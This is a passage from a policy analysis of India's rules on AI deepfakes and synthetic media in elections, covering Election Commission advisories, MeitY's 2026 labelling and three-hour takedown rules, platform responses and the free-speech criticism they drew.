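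Raina (2024), who heads the unit, explains in *Year of elections* how it works. A voter forwards a suspicious recording or video to a WhatsApp number, where a bot guides her in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. Staff review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. When at least three tools indicate manipulation, staff send the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report on its website and sends it to the voter, along with any relevant fact-checks from its 12 partner media organisations.

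The unit had reviewed hundreds of different files by August. It saw few full deepfakes and many more videos that combined real or crudely edited footage with a synthetic voice. Its reports led ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-cloning software, to ban several users. This work did not require weakening WhatsApp's encryption, because voters chose what to share with the unit.

But people have to doubt a clip before they forward it for checking, and the most convincing fakes raise the fewest doubts. The report also goes back to the person who asked, while the clip keeps spreading through other groups. Garimella told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that 40% of the viral content he saw had already been fact-checked many times.

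Expert review also matters when a recording is genuine. In 2023 a BJP politician released two recordings in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister in Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan said both were AI fabrications. The Reuters Institute reported that experts thought someone might have tampered with the first but found the second authentic. If a regulator had removed both on the minister's word, voters would have lost access to an authentic recording.

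### What the companies did

Google restricted its Gemini chatbot's answers about the Indian election, announcing the change on 12 March in *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024). Gemini responded to questions about the election with a suggestion to try Google Search, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini will steer clear of election talk in India*. Google had announced similar limits for elections in the United States and the European Union in December 2023, so the row over Gemini's answer about Modi can't be the only reason for the limits in India. Voters could still look up a candidate's criminal cases through Search, but it took more effort.

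On 30 May 2024, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that it had closed accounts linked to several covert campaigns. One campaign belonged to STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm that had used OpenAI's models to write articles and social media comments. Most of the material concerned Gaza, but in May the firm began producing comments that criticised the BJP and praised the opposition Congress party. According to The News Minute's *Israeli company attempted to influence voters by targeting BJP*, OpenAI said that it disrupted the Indian activity within 24 hours and that the operation had not meaningfully increased its audience.

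The BJP called the operation a "dangerous threat" to democracy and complained that OpenAI should have told the public as soon as it found out. When OpenAI disclosed the operation on 30 May, only the last phase of voting remained. The demand for prompt disclosure is reasonable, though voters had little to guard against if almost nobody had read the posts. OpenAI was less thorough in policing its own store for custom chatbots. BOOM reported finding at least eight chatbots there that were built for the Indian elections, in breach of the company's ban on campaigning.

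Meta relied on labels. Its partner fact-checkers could mark a post with labels such as "False", "Altered" or "Satire", and Meta then showed altered posts to fewer people. It also required political advertisers to disclose realistic AI images, video and audio. The Thomson Reuters Foundation found that many videos that fact-checkers had already debunked carried the wrong label or none. One video, edited so that Modi appeared to ask for votes for a rival party, was labelled "Partly False".

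The campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International tested Meta's advertising checks by submitting 22 adverts between 8 and 13 May, according to Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024). The adverts were in five languages, used AI images and targeted districts in the 48-hour "silence period" before polling, when the law restricts campaigning. Some called for the killing of Muslims, and one called for the execution of an opposition leader. Meta approved 14 within 24 hours. According to Ekō's full report, Meta rejected five for hate speech or incitement and three because they might count as political adverts from an unauthorised account. The researchers withdrew all the approved adverts before anyone saw them.

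Meta told Storyboard18 that it couldn't comment on the claims because the researchers had deleted the adverts immediately, and that it also reviews adverts after they go live. The test could not show how many would have passed that second review. Approving a call to burn Muslims is still a serious failure, and any later review would have come after some voters had seen it. The test provides less evidence about AI than its title suggests, because Ekō submitted no matching adverts with ordinary photographs to show whether the AI images made approval easier. The text was the worst part of these adverts, and an accurate AI label would not have made it less dangerous.

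### What election-integrity groups asked for

Before voting began, eleven Indian groups, including IFF and the Association for Democratic Reforms, which campaigns for cleaner elections, wrote to the Election Commission. The Wire published the letter. The groups complained that the debate about deepfakes focused on platforms and paid too little attention to politicians who used deepfakes. They wanted the Commission to make parties disclose their social media accounts, their consultants and all their digital spending. They also wanted candidates to promise publicly not to use deepfakes to mislead voters. Platforms had followed a voluntary code since 2019, and the groups wanted an independent organisation to draft a stronger replacement in an open process.

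In a separate letter (*Urgent need for intervention on generative AI and manipulated media content*), IFF, SFLC.in and Access Now asked the Commission to use its constitutional powers over elections and direct the platforms to assess the risks to the election, set up dedicated teams and make sure that users could recognise AI content from its label.

IFF therefore wanted some of the same results as MeitY, including labels, but opposed the ministry's method. The eleven groups also asked in their letter for public records of what platforms removed. But the letter about platforms called for "reasonable, proportionate, and effective" measures without defining them, which is nearly as vague as the electoral clause in MeitY's advisory. A platform that receives such a vague direction during an election has the same reason to delete too much, whoever sends it.

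### The High Court and the three-hour rule

The lawyers' organisation Lawyer's Voice asked the Delhi High Court to order the Commission to issue guidelines on deepfakes. It also wanted platforms to block deepfakes of candidates and public figures until the results were out. The Tribune reported that the court heard the case on 2 May, when two of the seven phases were over and more than 300 constituencies had yet to vote.

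The judges refused to write a policy in the middle of an election. "You'll have to live with it," they told the petitioner, according to NDTV, adding that such rules should have come before the vote. They asked the Commission to decide the matter by 6 May. The petitioner's lawyer had argued that giving platforms 24 hours to remove a fake was too long, and that the Commission should approve political posts in advance, as it does television adverts. The judges doubted the second idea and compared it to making a politician get permission before speaking to a crowd in the street.

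The Commission's lawyer said that platforms had already taken down the fakes mentioned in the petition, which were of Shah, the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi and two film stars, and that the authorities had filed criminal complaints. So existing law could be used against well-known fakes. The petitioner wanted faster removal, but the lawyer did not say how long each removal had taken.

BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* reported that a BJP delegation had also asked the Commission for urgent measures about a week before it acted. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, led the delegation. In this case, at least, he had to persuade a separate body, which then addressed its instructions to every party, including his own.

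The Election Commission of India issued its advisory on 6 May, the day before the third phase of voting. According to *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), parties must not publish deepfakes or information that is "patently false, untrue or misleading". They must remove such content within three hours of learning about it and warn the party member responsible. They must also report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms. If a problem persists, they should go to the Grievance Appellate Committee, whose members the central government appoints.

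The advisory let parties use AI for translation, greetings and authorised voice clones without labelling any of it. It put no new duty on platforms or ordinary users, so it threatens free speech much less than MeitY's letters. But "misleading" is a very broad word in a campaign, and a party could use it to complain about nearly any hostile post by a rival.

The bigger weakness is that parties can leave others to publish such material. The eleven groups had cited an analysis of Meta's advertising records, which found that pages that promoted the BJP but had no official link to it spent more on adverts than the party's own pages. The false polls about Mahabal Mishra appeared on Facebook and X after the advisory took effect. The three-hour limit did not apply to either platform, and AAP had nothing to delete unless one of its own accounts had posted the polls.

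## Labelling and three-hour removal rules, 2025 to 2026

In May 2024 the Election Commission set a three-hour limit for removal that applied only to parties' own posts. By the end of February 2026 MeitY had given platforms a three-hour limit too, and both bodies had introduced labels for AI content. The Commission's rules cover campaign material, while the ministry's apply year-round to anything people post.

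### The Election Commission's rules for parties

The first new advisory came during the campaign for Delhi's state assembly. On 10 and 13 January 2025 AAP, which then governed Delhi, posted AI videos of Modi and Shah on its official X account. One video put BJP leaders' faces on the villains in a Bollywood film scene and changed the dialogue to a discussion of the Delhi election. Delhi Police opened a criminal case against AAP over the "objectionable" videos, as Joy reported in *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025* (2025).

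Opening a case only starts an investigation, but the film parody was an odd thing to investigate because few viewers could have mistaken it for a real meeting of ministers. Delhi Police report to the home ministry, which Shah heads, so one of the politicians in the videos oversaw the police investigating them.

The Commission took a milder approach on 16 January, when it advised parties to label any campaign material that AI had generated or significantly altered, with words such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Under that advisory, AAP could have kept its parody online by labelling it. The Commission did not specify how large a label had to be.

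The Election Commission of India returned to the subject on 9 October 2025, three days after announcing the Bihar state election. It reminded parties that the Model Code of Conduct also applies to what they post online. In its press note, *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025), it singled out AI videos that target rivals.

A much more detailed advisory followed on 24 October. Joy (2025), in *Contaminating level-playing field*, quoted the Commission's reasons at length. It was worried about realistic fakes of political leaders "making electorally sensitive messages", and about the ability of such content to "masquerade as the truth". Parties now had to do the following:

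- cover at least 10% of the visible area with the label, or use the first 10% of an audio clip for it
- name whoever was responsible for generating the content, in the caption or the metadata
- keep records of all AI campaign material, with creator details and timestamps, for the Commission to inspect
- take misleading synthetic content off their official accounts within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report

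The advisory also barred parties from publishing or forwarding unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent and is likely to deceive voters. According to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025), the Commission relied on its powers under Article 324 of the Constitution.

The record-keeping duty may prove the most useful of these because it gives the Commission something to check afterwards, whereas labelling depends on the party's honesty when it posts. But the duties still apply only to parties, candidates and their representatives, so, as in 2024, they do not cover unofficial pages that support a party.

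### The ministry's rules for platforms

The Commission took its 10% label from a draft that MeitY had published two days earlier, on 22 October. The ministry changed that draft a good deal before notifying the final rules on 10 February 2026. The comparison below uses the text of both documents, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) and *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026).

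| Subject | Draft of 22 October 2025 | Rules in force since 20 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content covered | Any computer-made or altered information that reasonably appears authentic or true | Audio and visual content only, if it shows a person or event that seems real |
| Exemptions | None | Good-faith editing; documents and teaching material; accessibility and translation |
| Label | At least 10% of the display, or the first 10% of audio | Prominent and easy to notice, with no set size |
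| Permanent identifier | Allowed in place of a label, if people could see or hear it | Required as well as a label, as far as technically feasible |
| Unlawful synthetic content | No new duty to block it | Services must use technical measures to stop users making or sharing it |
| Removal after a court or government order | No change from 36 hours | Three hours |
| Removal after a complaint about nudity or impersonation | No change from 24 hours | Two hours |

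The rules cover "synthetically generated information". To qualify, content must appear "real, authentic or true" and depict a person or event that viewers are likely to think is real. The rules therefore cover a convincing clone of Modi's voice but not a drawn cartoon of him. They probably also cover a realistic AI newsreader, because the definition does not require that the person exist.

Routine editing is exempt if it does not change the meaning. The ministry's guidance, which ThePrint summarised, gives the examples of removing background noise and steadying a shaky video. Translation is exempt only if it does not generate or alter any material part of the original, so a speech dubbed in a cloned voice may still need a label. The rules do not exempt satire.

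Some guides to the rules still misstate the labelling requirement. LawSikho (2026), a legal-training company, told readers that the label must cover 10% of the picture or the first 10% of the audio. The gazette contains no such figure, and WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomed its removal because the requirement was impractical. The figure remains only in the Election Commission's advisory, so a party must meet a stricter standard than the platform that carries its advert. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reported that the Commission applied the 10% requirement in Tamil Nadu's 2026 election.

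The new duties do not apply to a chatbot's written answers either, although the ministry's March 2024 advisory had asked for labels on synthetic text. If a chatbot wrongly tells a voter in Pune that a candidate has a criminal conviction, the 2026 rules do not require a label on the answer. SFLC.in's *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) welcomed this exclusion and noted that text is still ordinary "information" under the IT Act. The older ban on misinformation can therefore apply to the answer if the chatbot counts as an intermediary.

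Services that let people make or share synthetic content must also try to block unlawful material. The rules list sexual and privacy-invading material, false documents, and content that helps people obtain weapons or explosives. The important item for elections is content that falsely depicts a person or event "in a manner that is likely to deceive", whether or not it harms anyone. A realistic video of a minister opening a hospital that was never built would be banned, though it is hard to place under any of the grounds in Article 19(2).

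The shorter deadlines apply to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it, as the technology trade group CCIA (2026) noted. Reports in August 2026 of a "proposed" three-hour limit were out of date, since the limit had been in force for six months.

### A party's 60-second clip

Suppose a party in Uttar Pradesh posts a 60-second recording on Facebook in which a clone of its leader's voice, used with the leader's consent, promises free electricity. Under the Commission's advisory, the first six seconds must disclose that the voice is synthetic. The caption or metadata must name whoever generated the recording, and the party must keep a record of who made it and when.

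If the company whose software cloned the voice counts as an intermediary, it must put a spoken disclosure at the start of the clip and embed an identifier that leads back to its software. Facebook must ask the party before publication whether the clip is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and display a label. Facebook's label can be shorter than six seconds as long as it is prominent.

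Only a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer starts the three-hour clock, so a rival party can't start it by alleging that the clip is unlawful. The officer doesn't need a judge's approval, but a police officer who issues a notice must be a deputy inspector general or above. The Commission can separately tell the party that posted the clip to take it off its own account.

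If the clip clones the rival leader's voice instead, he can complain to Facebook himself, and Facebook has two hours to remove an impersonation. In that time its staff must work out whether he is telling the truth, which required outside experts in the case of the Thiagarajan recordings.

### The arguments over speed, satire and secrecy

The government introduced the rules mainly because of the growing misuse of synthetic media. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, an explainer on a government information portal, lists deepfakes and misinformation that can mislead users, violate their privacy or threaten national integrity. Elections are a good argument for speed, because under the old limit a platform could take 36 hours of the 48-hour silence period to obey a removal order. But the three hours begin only when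 the platform receives the order, and the rules set no limit on how long an official may take to notice a fake and order its removal.

IFF objected that the new deadlines "eliminate any meaningful human review" and would push platforms towards automated removal. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) published the group's statement in full. (The statement wrongly says the two-hour limit is for orders from the Grievance Appellate Committee. The gazette applies it to complaints about nudity and impersonation.) SFLC.in made the same objection and criticised the ministry for shortening the deadlines regardless of the kind of violation.

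WITNESS accepted very fast removal of child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, because each view further harms an identifiable victim. It objected to applying the same three-hour limit to alleged defamation. The distinction is sensible because an intimate image is usually easy to recognise, though consent can be harder to establish, while a claim that a politician took a bribe may take days to check.

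The rules also make it safer for a platform to delete content than to wait. A platform that removes content in line with the rules keeps its safe harbour, even if the content turns out to be lawful. If a platform knowingly fails to act on synthetic content that breaks the rules, the ministry can treat it as having failed in its duties, and the platform may lose that protection.

The groups disagreed about satire. SFLC.in praised the ministry for "strictly defining" which synthetic content is unlawful, while IFF thought the wording on false depictions was broad enough to cover satire, parody and political commentary. The words "likely to deceive" protect an obvious joke, and on a fair reading AAP's film parody would need only a label. But SFLC.in's praise is too generous, because the list of banned content is open-ended. Services must also block synthetic content that breaks "any law for the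 time being in force", so their software would have to check each clip against most of Indian law before anyone sees it.

WITNESS, which tests AI-detection tools, says they aren't reliable enough for this work because they give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, wrongly flag real footage and miss sophisticated fakes. A voter's phone video of a real assault at a polling station could therefore end up with an AI label, and the rules give her no right to be told or to appeal. In its comments on the draft rules, WITNESS asked for notice, appeals and published figures on removals and errors, but the ministry adopted none of these.

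The rules could also expose anonymous critics. A platform that finds unlawful synthetic content must take "appropriate action", which can include giving the user's identity to a complainant who is a victim. A politician could claim to be the victim of a parody to find out who made it. Disclosure must be "in accordance with applicable law", but the text does not expressly require a court order. IFF described this as mandatory disclosure without judicial oversight, which is stronger than what the text says.

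The ministry consulted the public mainly on labels. After the consultation ended, it added the identity provision and the three-hour limit, the powers that matter most for political speech. CCIA and WITNESS both complained about such additions.

### The 2026 state elections

On 15 March 2026, less than a month after the rules took effect, the Commission announced elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry. On 19 April it reported that officials had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 social media posts since the announcement. Some headlines gave the impression that these posts were AI fakes.

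The Election Commission of India's press note, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), does not support that reading. The figure covers every kind of violation, with no separate count for AI. It also includes posts that officials answered with a clarification or rebuttal and posts that led to police cases, so the number removed was below 11,000 by an unknown amount. The total averages more than 300 posts a day, which is evidence of busy enforcement but not of a surge in deepfakes.

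The categories are also broad. Officials monitored breaches of the Model Code, posts that might disturb law and order, and "false narratives against polling process or machinery". The press note puts false claims that polling has moved to another day under the same heading as claims that the voter rolls are unfair. Quick removal is easy to defend for the first kind, which can make people miss their chance to vote, but the second kind is a criticism of the Commission itself.

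State IT officers appointed under the IT Act did the monitoring and took the action, not the Commission's own staff. The Commission also said it had directed that platforms act on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of learning about it. This direction is broader than MeitY's rule because content can mislead voters without being unlawful.

### Removals of political posts in 2026

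Officials send many of their notices through Sahyog, the portal that X challenged in court. The home ministry's cybercrime centre set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). An amendment to the IT Rules formalised the portal in October 2025. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) quotes IFF's prediction that it would become "the primary censorship tool", because it is simpler and faster than section 69A and involves no hearing, independent committee or public disclosure.

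Government departments asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July 2026, as Mishra reported in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (2026). The states made 82% of the requests. The conflict of interest therefore extends beyond the BJP and the national government, because each state's ruling party must also defend its record in elections.

Meta's figures rose far more sharply, from 28,000 items restricted in India in the first half of 2025 to 5.44 million in the first half of 2026, Surya and Usmani reported in *Blocked, never told why*. One possible reason is a little-noticed change in the February rules. Large platforms previously only had to try to use tools that find exact copies of content they had already removed on an order. Now they must use them, so one order can lead to the removal of a great many posts.

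The government's Press Information Bureau said that most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the content taken down after youth protests in May 2026 was political. The two claims cover different periods, so both could be true, and neither includes a count of AI content.

What officials remove from political debate is a better test of the rules than the totals. In spring 2026 IFF complained of growing censorship of political speech, including parody and satire of the prime minister, in a statement published by The Wire (2026). Its complaint was about political speech in general and not about AI. The individual cases that Surya and Usmani described late in the year had little to do with deepfakes either:

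| Removed or restricted | AI fake? | About an election? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy's satirical X post about the DMK, a Tamil Nadu party, and a bill on redrawing constituencies | Not described as one | About representation, not a campaign |
| Raman Kumar's Instagram video on whether a women's quota would help disadvantaged castes and tribes | Not described as one | About representation, not a campaign |

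Rangaswamy learned that the request had come from MeitY. Kumar got no clear reason and did not know who had made the request. Rangaswamy's target was the DMK, not the BJP, so his case doesn't fit a simple account of ministers deleting criticism of themselves. SFLC.in counted 24 blocking orders linked to the constituencies bill alone. These cases are a reason to doubt that officials would use a fast removal power only against deceptive fakes, though they don't show that the AI rules caused the removals.

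In October, protesters demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content about the protests and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). It also said that platforms' actions had to comply with the IT Act and Rules. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) described the removals during the protests as a crackdown on dissent. A fake video of a riot could have put people in danger, but an accusation against the official who runs elections could also easily be called "misleading".

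It is often hard to find out who ordered a removal. In late October, a senior MeitY official said the ministry was not issuing takedown orders (Hindustan Times, *Takedown orders not issued by Meity*, 2026). A few weeks later, Rangaswamy's notice named the ministry. The official may have meant only section 79 notices, not section 69A blocking orders. Surya and Usmani reported that a right-to-information request for details of Sahyog notices went unanswered.

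MeitY's December advisory on sharing takedown notices, which Hindustan Times reported, addresses part of this problem, since Kumar might at least learn who objected to his video and why. But the advisory does not cover section 69A orders, so it would not help Rangaswamy if the ministry used that section against him. It also provides for notifying users of a removal, but not for hearing them beforehand.

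X's appeal is still on hold, and the Supreme Court has yet to decide whether Sahyog is lawful. The labelling rule may also change again, because the draft Second Amendment would require the label to stay visible throughout a video (SFLC.in, 2026).

Uttar Pradesh, Punjab and several other states are due to vote in 2027. Unless the rules change first, these will be the first elections in Uttar Pradesh and Punjab in which a platform has three hours to obey a removal order. In June 2026, the Election Commission of India brought together more than 350 media and communication officers, including some from states with upcoming elections, according to its *ECI holds One-day conference for Media and Communication Officers* (2026).
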